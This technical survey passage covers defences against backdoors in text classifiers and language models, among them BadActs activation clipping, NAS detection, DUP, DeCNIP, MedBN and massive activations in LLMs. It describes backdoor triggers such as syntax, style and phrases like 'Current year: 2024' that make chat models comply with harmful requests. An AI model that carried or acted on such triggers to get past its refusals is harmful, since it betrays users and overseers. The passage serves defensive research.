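UNIT's upper bounds don't stop a trigger from lowering a neuron's activation. *BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds a lower bound for each neuron and tests the method on BERT, a transformer often used for text classification. BERT has 12 blocks, each of which outputs 768 numbers for every token. Each block ends with layer normalisation instead of a ReLU, so its outputs can be positive or negative. Before a learned scale and shift, the 768 numbers average zero, so a trigger that raises some of them must lower others.

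Suppose a neuron averages 0.2 on clean text and has a weight of −3 in the target logit, so it normally contributes −0.6. If a trigger pushes the neuron down to −2.4, the contribution becomes 7.2. A lower bound of −0.7 limits the contribution to 2.1, while an upper bound alone would leave it at 7.2.

### Triggers with no word to delete

Early backdoors in text classifiers used a rare word such as "cf" or a fixed sentence such as "I watch this 3D movie" as the trigger. Defenders could try to find and delete the inserted words. ONION removes words that make a text much less predictable to a language model, and AttDef removes words that contribute unusually strongly to the classifier's prediction.

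Later attacks rewrite the whole text. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a sentence structure as the trigger: a subordinate clause at the front, which was rare in the training texts. A paraphrasing model turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used a writing style, such as that of the Bible or of song lyrics, and chose the one that the victim model could most easily distinguish from ordinary text. Both attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time in nearly all tests, and neither leaves a fixed word for a defender to delete. Sentence structure is still a common test case, for example in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026).

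### Counting neurons outside their usual range

BadActs has a detector that flags suspicious texts and a purifier that clips their activations. The defender needs a small set of clean texts but doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class.

The detector uses all 12 × 768 = 9,216 block outputs. It measures each neuron's mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i on clean texts, then gives each new text x a neuron activation state (NAS) score:

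NAS(x) = (1/N) Σ_i 1[μ_i − kσ_i ≤ r_i ≤ μ_i + kσ_i]

Here N is the number of neurons, r_i is the activation of neuron i, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Yi and colleagues set k to 3, so the score is the share of neurons whose activation is within three standard deviations of its clean mean. A low score is suspicious. If 300 of the 9,216 neurons are out of range, the score is 0.967.

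The defender sets the threshold by choosing a false-rejection rate, the share of clean texts the detector may flag by mistake. For a rate of a%, the threshold is the a-th percentile of the scores on held-out clean texts. With 1,000 such texts and a rate of 20%, it is roughly the 200th lowest score. The main experiments use 20%. A false alarm often does no harm because BadActs still classifies flagged texts after clipping their activations, but this rate would be far too high if the system refused to answer them.

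### Learning the narrowest intervals

The purifier applies a two-sided clip, with a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. It looks for the narrowest intervals that keep the classifier accurate:

minimise Σ_b ‖u_b − l_b‖, subject to clean accuracy ≥ π

The lists u_b and l_b contain the bounds for block b, and π might allow a drop of up to three percentage points. As in MMBM, whose optimisation BadActs extends, gradient descent works on a smooth substitute:

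L = average of [ḡ_c(x) − g_c(x)]² + λ Σ_b ‖u_b − l_b‖

Here g_c and ḡ_c are again the logits before and after clipping.

MMBM penalises the size of the bounds, which would not suit neurons with negative activations. If a neuron's clean values lie between −3 and −2, a penalty on size pulls both bounds towards zero, which tightens the lower bound but loosens the upper one. A penalty on width narrows the interval from both sides, whether its values are negative or positive.

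### Results on four datasets

The tests used film reviews (SST-2), other reviews (YELP), offensive posts (HSOL) and news articles on four topics (AG News). The attacker poisoned 20% of the training texts. Without a defence, attack success rates ranged from 86% to 100%.

The NAS detector had an average AUROC of 95.80%, compared with 86.09% for DAN, which measures an input's distance from clean texts in the hidden layers. STRIP averaged 51.89%, close to random guessing. NAS was the best detector in 13 of the 16 combinations of dataset and attack. Its lowest AUROCs were 85.37% for the syntax trigger on HSOL and 87.37% for the style trigger on SST-2.

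With both parts in use, BadActs reduced average attack success to 23.90%, compared with 71.23% for AttDef, the better of the two word-removal methods. Clean accuracy was 93.10% with BadActs and 88.90% with AttDef. The averages hide large differences in attack success, shown here in per cent:

| Trigger | SST-2 | YELP | HSOL | AG News | BadActs average | AttDef average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
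| Rare word | 18.86 | 6.60 | 6.19 | 7.89 | 9.89 | 28.66 |
| Fixed sentence | 31.25 | 19.25 | 9.98 | 1.53 | 15.50 | 73.35 |
| Bible style | 57.68 | 27.12 | 47.30 | 10.51 | 35.65 | 89.81 |
| Syntax | 48.79 | 31.25 | 46.34 | 11.84 | 34.56 | 93.09 |

The paper prints 51.21% for the syntax attack on SST-2, but that is the source accuracy. The correct figure is 48.79%, because the two must add up to 100% when there are two classes, and only 48.79% gives the reported average.

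AttDef is a weak baseline for the last two rows, because *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023), which introduced it, tested it on inserted words and sentences. The comparison on rare words is fairer, and there BadActs still leaves about a third as many successful attacks as AttDef.

Some of the attack success that remains with BadActs would occur without a backdoor. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) suggests that style transfer can change a text's true label. On HSOL, a model trained on clean data classified 39.66% of the texts with the syntax trigger as the attacker's class, not far below the 46.34% for the backdoored model with BadActs. On SST-2, however, the clean model misclassified only 19.63% of the reviews in Bible style, compared with 57.68% for the backdoored model with BadActs, so BadActs left much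 of that backdoor intact.

### Purifying every input

Without the detector, BadActs clips the activations of every text. Compared with the full method, this lowers average attack success only from 23.90% to 22.31%, and it lowers clean accuracy from 93.10% to 90.71%. The undefended models averaged about 93.5% clean accuracy, so the detector avoids most of the loss. Clean accuracy falls most on SST-2. In the model with the syntax backdoor, it was 88.58% without a defence, 88.36% with the full method and 81.88% when every text was clipped.

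Removing the detector from BadActs reduced the style trigger's success rate on HSOL from 47.30% to 36.44%, so the detector had let many triggered texts through unclipped. On SST-2, removing it reduced the rate only from 57.68% to 53.73%, so the intervals themselves are too wide to stop the trigger there.

A lower false-rejection rate weakens the defence. At 10%, average attack success was 27.19%. Raising the rate from 20% to 40% reduced average attack success by only 1.25 percentage points and clean accuracy by 0.47 points, so 20% is a sensible setting for these attacks.

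### The three-deviation rule and the Gaussian assumption

Yi and colleagues chose k = 3 because 99.7% of a Gaussian's values lie within three standard deviations of the mean. They also measured average AUROC for other values of k. The table shows their results and adds how many of the 9,216 neurons would be out of range on an average clean text if activations were Gaussian. It also gives the upper limit on that number for any distribution, from Chebyshev's inequality.

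| k | AUROC | Out of range if Gaussian | Maximum for any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.02% | 419 | 2,304 |
| 3 | 95.80% | 25 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 96.09% | 0.6 | 576 |
| 5 | 92.03% | 0.005 | 369 |

Detection changes little between k = 2 and k = 4, although the number of neurons expected outside their intervals under a Gaussian distribution falls from hundreds to less than one. The Gaussian assumption does not have to be accurate, because the detector's threshold comes from the measured scores of clean texts. Heavier tails therefore lower the threshold without causing more false alarms. The Gaussian rule only suggests a starting value for k, and 4 would have worked slightly better.

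The shape of a neuron's activation distribution matters more when it has two peaks. Suppose a neuron in a late block outputs about −1 for negative reviews and 1 for positive ones. Over all clean reviews, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about 1, so the detector accepts anything from −3 to 3. It would miss a trigger that moves a negative review's activation from −1 to 1. The purifier's interval also has to include both peaks. BadActs therefore depends on triggers pushing activations beyond the target class's usual values. Even so, it lost only some of its effectiveness when the attacker trained triggered activations to resemble clean ones.

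### Retests on other models

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) retested the NAS detector on four language models, at a false-rejection rate of about 5%. The detector's average AUROC across three datasets was 94.58%, close to the original result, but it missed many attacks. The table gives the percentage of triggered SST-2 reviews that the detector accepted as clean.

| Trigger | BERT | BART | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
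|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.32 | 80.92 | 82.57 | 83.22 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.00 | 89.91 | 86.84 | 7.02 |
| Bible style | 60.20 | 0.00 | 9.32 | 0.11 |
| Syntax | 91.67 | 86.40 | 78.18 | 85.64 |

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a strict threshold. If every triggered text scored at the 6th percentile of clean texts, AUROC would be 94%, but a threshold at the 5th percentile would catch none of them. A threshold at the 20th percentile would catch them all, which supports the loose setting in BadActs. The table also shows that style triggers are not always the hardest to detect, since the detector found them far more easily than rare-word triggers in the three models other than BERT.

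Hu and colleagues' own detector measures how far a text is from clean texts in the blocks that best separate the classes. It also looks for changes between blocks that follow one dominant direction. At a similar false-rejection rate, it missed an average of 6.34% of triggered texts across all models and datasets, compared with 32.54% for NAS.

### Defences that change the model

DUP then uses the flagged texts to retrain a small set of added weights. This training pushes the model's predictions on flagged texts away from its original ones while keeping its answers on clean texts correct. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead asks a large language model to guess the trigger, refines the guesses using the victim model's responses, and retrains the victim on correctly labelled texts with the trigger added. It needs the poisoned training set, which a BadActs user does not have.

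Both papers also tested BadActs on BERT. The table gives attack success on SST-2 in per cent.

| Trigger | BadActs, original test | BadActs, DUP paper | BadActs, BadLLM-TG paper | DUP | BadLLM-TG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 18.86 | 37.83 | 18.38 | 1.64 | 14.76 |
| Fixed sentence | 31.25 | 53.86 | 50.55 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Bible style | 57.68 | 45.55 | 56.84 | 5.81 | 25.13 |
| Syntax | 48.79 | 42.08 | 82.30 | 5.48 | 14.36 |

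DUP is clearly better than BadActs here, with clean accuracy between 88.96% and 90.17%. Its figures for style and syntax are lower than the error rates of the clean models in Yi and colleagues' tests, possibly because SST-2 has only two classes, so moving a flagged review out of the wrong class puts it in the right one.

BadActs did worse overall in these later tests. Across SST-2, HSOL and AG News, Zhang and colleagues measured an average attack success of 51.06%, about twice the average in the original results for the same datasets. With a rare-word trigger on AG News, attack success was 92.83% with BadActs and 83.55% without any defence. The original paper reported 7.89% with BadActs. The discrepancy probably comes from how each group fitted the intervals, but it means users cannot rely on the published figures.

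Pruning parts of the attention layers gives more modest results. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, reduced the success rate of the syntax trigger on SST-2 to 31.71% and that of the style trigger to 28.11%, with clean accuracy above 91%. Ordinary fine-tuning on their roughly 60,000 clean training texts had already lowered the rates to 41.73% and 35.37%. According to *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025), an earlier pruning method, PURE, struggles with such triggers because they contain no single token on which attention can concentrate.

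### Critical neuron isolation pruning

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, extended neuron-level repair to chat models, where a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. Their method, DeCNIP, first searches for three tokens that make the model respond to harmful requests as it does to harmless ones. It then compares each neuron's mean activation with the trigger, A_trig, and without it, A_normal. It selects neurons that meet either of two conditions:

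- both means are positive, A_trig − A_normal > η, and (A_trig − A_normal)/A_normal > λ
- the means have opposite signs, and |A_trig − A_normal| > η

With η = 1 and λ = 0.25, a rise from 2 to 3.5 and a change from 0.5 to −1 both qualify. A fall from −1 to −4 does not, although a lower bound like BadActs' would limit it. DeCNIP multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a small factor, listed as 0.01 in the paper's settings. This weakens the neurons on every input, whereas an interval leaves ordinary values unchanged. DeCNIP affects only about 0.1% of neurons and needs no clipping at run time, because the repair is part of the weights.

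Across five models and four attacks, DeCNIP reduced the average success rate of attacks using the real triggers from 65.18% to 2.52%. The best of seven other defences, a form of fine-tuning, reduced it to 22.61%. DeCNIP kept about 97% of the models' performance on ordinary tasks. On Llama-2-70B, DeCNIP reduced attack success from 56.53% to 7.33%.

The trigger search accepted a candidate only if its success rate was high enough relative to the real trigger's, which a defender cannot measure. Li and colleagues tested only fixed words and phrases as triggers, such as "BadMagic" and "Current year: 2024". If the trigger is a sentence structure or a writing style, a search for three tokens may find nothing that activates the backdoor. The study also did not compare DeCNIP with BadActs.

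## Small, missing or contaminated clean data

BadActs, UNIT and BNA estimate normal activations from inputs that the defender trusts. A defender who downloads a model may have only a few dozen such inputs, or a larger set in which an attacker has hidden triggered ones. Bounds estimated from a small sample are unreliable and often too tight for ordinary inputs, and triggered inputs in the sample make the bounds too loose to stop the trigger.

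### The largest of fifty values

The simplest bound is a neuron's largest activation on the clean sample. Suppose the sample has n inputs and a new clean input comes from the same distribution. Each of the n + 1 activations is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one exceeds the bound with probability 1/(n + 1). This holds for any continuous distribution of activations. For a ReLU neuron that often outputs zero, the probability is at most 1/(n + 1), because a tie at zero does not exceed the bound.

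When 50 images are used to set the bounds, the probability that an ordinary image pushes a given neuron above its bound is 1/51, or about 2%. In a network with 10,000 neurons, that is an average of about 200 neurons per image. With 1,000 images, the average falls to about 10. Neurons that respond to the same feature tend to exceed their bounds together, so a typical image may push very few neurons above their bounds while an unusual one pushes far more than 200.

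The damage also depends on how far activations exceed the bound. If activations are exponentially distributed, those above any bound exceed it by one standard deviation on average. The average excess is only 0.37 standard deviations for a Gaussian with the bound at the 98th percentile.

If the bound is the largest activation in the clean data, more data make clipping rarer but also raise the bound. The largest of 50 exponential values lies on average 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 5,000 lies 8.1 above it, so a trigger can push activations much higher before they are clipped.

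### UNIT and BNA with less data

UNIT sets each starting bound from only a mean and a standard deviation, then uses validation images to check how far it can tighten the bound. A small sample makes that check less reliable. The table applies UNIT's four-to-one split and its allowed loss of two percentage points to different shares of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The last column gives the calculated chance that one check would accept bounds that actually turn 5% of all answers from right to wrong.

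| Share of training data | Fitting images | Validation images | Lost answers allowed | Chance of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 20 | below 0.01% |
| 5% | 2,000 | 500 | 10 | below 0.1% |
| 1% | 400 | 100 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 40 | 10 | 0 | 60% |

UNIT repeats the check about 50 times and keeps the tightest bounds that pass, so the overall risk is higher than the last column suggests. Cheng and colleagues report that validation accuracy generally predicts test accuracy well. When they used 1% of the training data, attack success stayed below 4%, but clean accuracy was about three percentage points below UNIT's average with 5% of the data. This suggests that validation accuracy is a less reliable predictor when there are fewer images. MMBM, by contrast, stopped fewer pixel and patch attacks when it had fewer images.

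BNA's main tests used about 100 images per class. Li and colleagues argue that it works better with scarce data than methods that retrain the network, and a rough calculation supports them. BNA fits only two numbers per channel and does not change the weights. If each image supplied one activation per channel, 100 images from each of nine source classes would give a standard error of 0.03 standard deviations for the channel's mean and about 2.4% for its standard deviation. With ten images per class, these errors would grow to 0.11 and 7.5%, which is still fairly accurate. Convolutional channels supply a value for every position in the image, so the real errors should be smaller.

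The histograms that BNA compares are noisier when clean data is scarce. If a neuron's activations spread evenly over 20 intervals, a histogram of 900 values differs from the true distribution by a total variation distance of about 0.06, and one of 90 values by about 0.18. BNA uses the same images with and without the estimated trigger, which cancels some of this noise. But an attack that redirects every class to the next leaves only one source class for each correction, so with ten images per class, each correction would use only ten images. The defender also has to reconstruct the trigger from those ten, and a poor reconstruction could do more harm than a noisy histogram.

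### Extrapolating the tail

A defender who wants a bound that clips one clean value in 10,000 but has only 1,000 values must make some assumption about the tail. Extreme value theory supplies one that covers most common distributions. If Z is the largest of many independent draws, its distribution approaches

P(Z < z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

where μ is a location, σ a scale and ξ a shape. The sign of the shape parameter separates three types of tail:

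- If ξ > 0, the tail is heavy. It thins out like a power of z and has no upper limit.
- If ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(z − μ)/σ)). Exponential and Gaussian distributions both belong to this type.
- If ξ < 0, the tail ends at a fixed value, μ − σ/ξ.

To set a bound, the defender can fit only the values above some threshold t. For a high enough threshold, the theory gives the chance that such a value exceeds t by more than y as

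(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ is now the scale of the excesses. If k of the n clean values exceed t, the bound that a new value exceeds with probability p is

u = t + (σ/ξ) × [(k/(np))^ξ − 1]

or t + σ × ln(k/(np)) when ξ = 0. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clean activations exceed 2.0, and their fitted scale is 0.2. The bound then depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape ξ | Bound that clips 0.1% | Bound that clips 0.01% |
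|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 2.46 | 2.56 |
| 0 | 2.78 | 3.24 |
| 0.3 | 3.49 | 5.63 |

With 50 values above the threshold and a true shape near zero, the standard error of the fitted shape is about 0.14. All three rows are therefore just about compatible with the same data, although the bound in the last row would barely weaken a trigger at 6.0. With 50 images in total, only two or three values would lie above a threshold at the 95th percentile, too few to fit a shape.

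*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to decide when a classifier should decline to answer, without clipping anything. For each training image, its method, SPADE, measures the distance in the network's hidden representation to the k-th nearest image of the same class. It then fits a distribution to the distances above a threshold, with a separate location, scale and shape for each class because some classes are more spread out than others. At test time, the classifier abstains if the input lies further from the predicted class than the fitted distribution allows at a chosen confidence level.

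Atienza and colleagues also prove a limited guarantee against adversarial inputs. SPADE rejects an altered image of one class unless its hidden representation comes close to another class. If the network never stretches distances by more than a factor K, the attacker must change the pixels by at least the remaining gap between the classes divided by K. The guarantee is weak when K is large and gives no protection when the classes overlap.

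On ImageNet, SPADE was slightly worse than a plain nearest-neighbour distance on four of five sets of unfamiliar images. The researchers suggest that this is because each fit uses data from only one class, which is one or two orders of magnitude less data. But when they discarded much of the CIFAR-100 training set, SPADE's detection performance stayed about the same, while the nearest-neighbour method's fell significantly. Against slightly altered CIFAR-10 images, SPADE's average AUROC was 86.10%, compared with 85.79% for nearest neighbours. A threshold that caught 95% of the altered images also rejected 54% of the ordinary ones.

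### When triggered inputs get into the clean data

An extreme value fit uses the largest values in the sample, which are the ones triggered inputs are most likely to supply. A bound set at the largest clean activation is just as vulnerable, since a single triggered image can raise it to the level the trigger produces. Bounds based on the mean and standard deviation fail more gradually as contamination increases.

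Suppose a neuron's clean activations are Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and every triggered input produces 6. If 10% of the supposedly clean inputs contain the trigger, the mean rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5. The variance becomes

0.9 × (0.25 + 0.5²) + 0.1 × 4.5² = 2.475

so the standard deviation is 1.57. The mean plus three standard deviations rises from 2.5 to 6.2, and the trigger passes unclipped. The median only moves to 1.07 and the converted MAD to 0.57, so the bound based on them is 2.8.

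| Triggered share | Mean plus three deviations | Median plus three converted MADs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| 40% | 10.4 | 5.8 |

The mean-based bound reaches the trigger's activation when 9.1% of the sample is triggered, and a stronger trigger would not change that percentage much. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 10% of any set of values can lie three or more standard deviations above its mean, so once more than 10% of the inputs are triggered, their activations cannot all lie above the bound.

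The median and the MAD break down only when about half the data are contaminated, but a clipping bound can become useless well before then. In this example, the bound based on the median reaches 6 when about 41% of the inputs are triggered.

This protection makes the bound less precise, which matters most when data are scarce. With 50 uncontaminated Gaussian values, the bound based on the mean varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 0.17, compared with about 0.26 for the bound based on the median. A defender would need roughly two and a half times as many clean inputs to make the median-based bound as precise as the mean-based one.

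### What the median costs in practice

MedBN measures a similar trade-off in working networks, though for a different attack. Some classifiers adapt to fog, noise or blur by recomputing their batch normalisation statistics from each batch of test images. An attacker who submits part of a batch can then distort the statistics and change the predictions for other people's images. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, replaced the mean with the median m and computed the scale from

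average of (z − m)²

They also tested a version that uses the MAD as the scale. The table compares both with ordinary batch normalisation on corrupted versions of three datasets. The attacker controlled 40 of the 200 images in each CIFAR batch and 20 of 200 in each ImageNet batch, and tried to make the model assign a chosen label to someone else's image. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and measure | Mean and deviation | MedBN | Median and MAD |
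|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, error without attack | 14.92 | 15.19 | 18.40 |
| CIFAR-10, attack success | 83.90 | 19.16 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-100, error without attack | 40.08 | 40.77 | 46.13 |
| CIFAR-100, attack success | 91.78 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, error without attack | 66.62 | 69.55 | 85.08 |
| ImageNet, attack success | 97.78 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Replacing only the mean removes most of the danger and raises the error by less than three percentage points. Also using the MAD helps much further only on CIFAR-10, and it makes the ImageNet classifier wrong far more often even without an attack. Park and colleagues therefore kept the scale based on squared deviations.

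Some of the harm from using the MAD may be avoidable. The formula in the paper lacks the factor of 1.4826 that makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. Without it, Gaussian activations come out 48% larger than the network was trained to handle. A clipping bound would avoid most of this harm anyway, because it changes only the values above it, whereas normalisation rescales every value.

However, MedBN's median and scale would make a poor clipping bound. In the example with 10% triggered inputs, the scale is 1.63 because the squared deviations from the median still include the trigger. A bound set three times this scale above the median is 5.96, which would barely reduce a trigger activation of 6.

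MedBN also works less well with smaller batches. On CIFAR-10, with about a fifth of each batch malicious, the attack success rate was 19.16% for batches of 200 and 29.14% for batches of 16. Increasing the malicious images in each batch of 200 from 40 to 80 raised the rate to 38.27%.

A defence for text-to-image models uses both the median and the MAD. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, studied diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. Their detector, NDDL, summarises the model's internal state at each step with measures such as the size of its channels and how widely its attention spreads. It normalises each measure x as

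(x − median)/(1.4826 × max(MAD, 10^−8))

using harmless prompts only. A small network learns to predict each step's measures from those of the step before, and large prediction errors suggest a trigger. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, NDDL classified 96.8% to 99.0% of prompts correctly across five attacks. The best earlier method fell to 89.3% on the hardest of them.

These results do not show how much the median contributes, because the paper does not compare it with the mean or contaminate the harmless prompts. NDDL also sets its final threshold at the mean error plus a multiple of the standard deviation, so triggered prompts in the validation set could still raise it. If a measure is identical for more than half of the harmless prompts, its MAD is zero. The constant 10^−8 then prevents division by zero, but a deviation of 0.01 still becomes a normalised value of about 670,000.

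### Choosing clean images from a poisoned training set

A defender who has the training data but cannot trust it can try to pick out the clean part. *PAD-FT* scores every training image with a symmetric cross-entropy:

½ × CE(prediction, label) + ½ × CE(label, prediction)

The first term is the usual training loss. The second swaps the roles of prediction and label, which makes the score less sensitive to wrong labels. The method keeps the lowest-scoring images from each class, 2,500 in total. It uses them to fit upper bounds on activations with MMBM's objective, then retrains only the last layer, partly by rewarding matching predictions for an image and a flipped or recoloured copy.

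The table averages the results over three triggers (a patch, a blended picture and a warp), with 5% and 10% of the training images poisoned. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, attack success | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 | 92.3 | 92.2 | 69.9 |
| MMBM with separate clean images | 18.7 | 85.5 | 0.3 | 61.3 |
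| Clipping with selected images | 18.6 | 84.7 | 0.3 | 64.6 |
| Clipping and retraining | 8.1 | 84.2 | 0.2 | 58.1 |

The selected images worked about as well as separate clean images for fitting the bounds. Retraining more than halved attack success on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it barely reduced attack success and lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, possibly because 2,500 images provide only 25 per class.

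A low loss does not prove that an image is clean, because a backdoored network confidently assigns triggered images to the target class, and their loss can be as low as that of ordinary images. In the worst case, every image selected from the target class contains the trigger, which would be 250 of 2,500 images (10%) on CIFAR-10 and 25 of 2,500 (1%) on CIFAR-100.

MMBM's objective offers little protection against such images because it tries to preserve their original logits. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 2 in one logit, and one of the 50 images used for fitting is triggered. If that image produces an activation of 6 while the rest stay below the bound z, the objective is 0.08(6 − z)² + λz. With λ = 0.1, the objective is smallest at z = 5.4, or at z = 5.9 if five images are triggered.

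MMBM then lowers the bound further only if accuracy, measured against the listed labels, stays at or above 95%. If 1% of the images are triggered, MMBM can get all of their listed labels wrong and still continue. If 10% are triggered, disabling the backdoor would lower the measured accuracy to 90% or less, so MMBM would loosen the bounds again and the trigger would still work. Retraining the last layer on the same images would then reinforce the attacker's label.

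The results suggest that selection did not fail this badly, since a separate clean set did no better. The paper does not report how many poisoned images the method selected. On CIFAR-10, with a patch trigger and 10% poisoning, clean accuracy rose and then fell as the selected set grew from 1,000 to 6,000 images, while attack success fell and then rose. *PAD-FT* attributes the later decline to poisoned images entering the set.

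### Clipping by z-score

The same three researchers also tried using the whole poisoned training set without selecting anything. At a Japanese security symposium in October 2024, Xu, Gu and Sakurai, in *Efficient Activation Clipping for Backdoor Defense in Image Classification*, set each neuron's bound at

c = μ + λσ

where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation on the training data. This limits the neuron's z-score to λ and needs no optimisation. The paper does not give the value of λ.

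The method was tested on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. The table gives attack success and clean accuracy as percentages. NAD retrains the network with a fine-tuned copy of itself as the teacher.

| Trigger | NAD | MMBM | Z-score clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 2.2, 88.7 | 1.1, 89.1 | 1.1, 90.2 |
| Blended picture | 10.3, 87.6 | 11.7, 83.8 | 9.8, 85.9 |
| Warp | 9.9, 90.7 | 10.1, 89.8 | 9.8, 90.9 |

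The simple rule matched or slightly beat MMBM on every figure, although NAD kept higher accuracy against the blended picture. But 1% poisoning is a favourable test for bounds based on the mean. In the earlier example, 1% contamination raised the three-deviation bound only from 2.5 to 3.2, still far below the trigger's activation. At the 5% and 10% rates in the *PAD-FT* tests, the bound would rise to 4.8 and 6.2. Using the median and MAD instead of the mean and standard deviation would keep it below 3 at all three rates, except in ReLU neurons that are usually zero.

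The paper's abstract describes clipping during training, but its main text describes repairing a network that has already learned the backdoor. The difference matters because a network trained with the bounds in place can learn a backdoor that works within them, as the sigmoid and tanh networks did in UNIT's tests.

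## Capping and clamping in large language models

Clipping each neuron a few standard deviations above its mean works only if the network doesn't need its most extreme values for normal operation. Image classifiers and BERT mostly don't need them, but many large language models depend on a handful of activations thousands of times larger than the rest. A bound set separately for each neuron would either remove these activations or be too high to limit anything else. Recent methods for language models therefore limit activations only along a chosen direction, or reset only selected features.

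### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600 and the median 0.2. At most four of roughly 40,000 activations in a layer's output were massive. They always occurred in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared after layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30, whatever the text was about.

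To test whether the model depended on these values, Sun and colleagues set all four to zero at the layer where they first appeared. Average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.47 to infinity. Zeroing the same number of medium-sized activations had no effect. Replacing the four massive activations with their averages over 100 texts left accuracy at 68.94%. The model therefore depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the text and work like the constant biases in an ordinary layer.

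Ordinary bounds work badly for a channel whose large values occur only at particular tokens. Suppose a channel outputs 2,500 at the first token of every 4,096-token text and stays close to zero elsewhere. Its mean is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 39, so a bound three standard deviations above the mean would be 118 and would remove 95% of the 2,500. A bound at the 99.9th percentile would be close to zero. A bound at the largest clean activation would preserve the 2,500, but it would also let a trigger raise the channel to 2,500 at any other token. Separate bounds for the tokens that normally have large values would avoid this. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of only 141, so the upper and lower bounds for its token could be fairly close together.

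Normalisation helps explain why losing one value does so much damage. Many language models apply RMSNorm before each block, which divides a token's activations by their overall size:

RMSNorm(h) = √d × h/‖h‖

Here d is the number of channels and ‖h‖ is the square root of the sum of their squared values. With 4,096 channels, one at 2,500 and the rest at 0.5, RMSNorm turns the large value into 64 and the others into 0.013. Clipping the large value to 118 before RMSNorm raises the others 20-fold, to 0.26, and zeroing it raises them 78-fold, to 1.0. The next block normally receives a near-constant input for this token, but after either change it also receives the detail in the other channels.

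Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that attention heads use these near-constant tokens as attention sinks, which draw a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. They also traced how massive activations begin and end in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the huge values, the middle blocks preserve them, and a few late blocks add values of about the same size with the opposite sign. If clipping removed most of the original value before the late blocks, they might leave a large negative one.

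Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single channel in the input to one feed-forward block controls whether massive activations appear. They appear only if the channel's value is high enough in some models, or low enough in others. Clipping that channel could therefore prevent massive activations further on in the network without clipping them directly.

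Models differ greatly in how much they depend on these values. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* repeated the zeroing test on a wide range of models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
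| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |

Replacing the values with their means changed none of these figures. The paper found no clear way to predict which models would be harmed. Models whose massive activations rise and fall abruptly tend to be more sensitive, but there are exceptions, so a defender would have to test each model.

Removing massive activations may also make a model easier to attack. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, consider a ReLU neuron with weights w and bias b, which switches on or off where w · x + b = 0. The distance of an input x from that boundary is

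|w · x + b|/‖w‖

If a neuron has weights of 1 and 2, inputs of 100 and 0.5, and no bias, the distance from its input to the boundary where it flips is about 45. Setting the 100 to zero reduces that distance to about 0.45, so a much smaller disturbance can flip the neuron. In the language model Pythia 160M, zeroing the six largest activations cut accuracy from 41.21% to 21.09% and the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack from 6.64% to 0.98%. Zeroing six random activations changed both figures by less than one percentage point. Some of the lost stability may reflect general damage to the model.

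### Kurtosis and the role of training

Kurtosis is a common measure of how strongly outliers dominate a set of values. For values x with mean μ, it is

average of (x − μ)⁴ / [average of (x − μ)²]²

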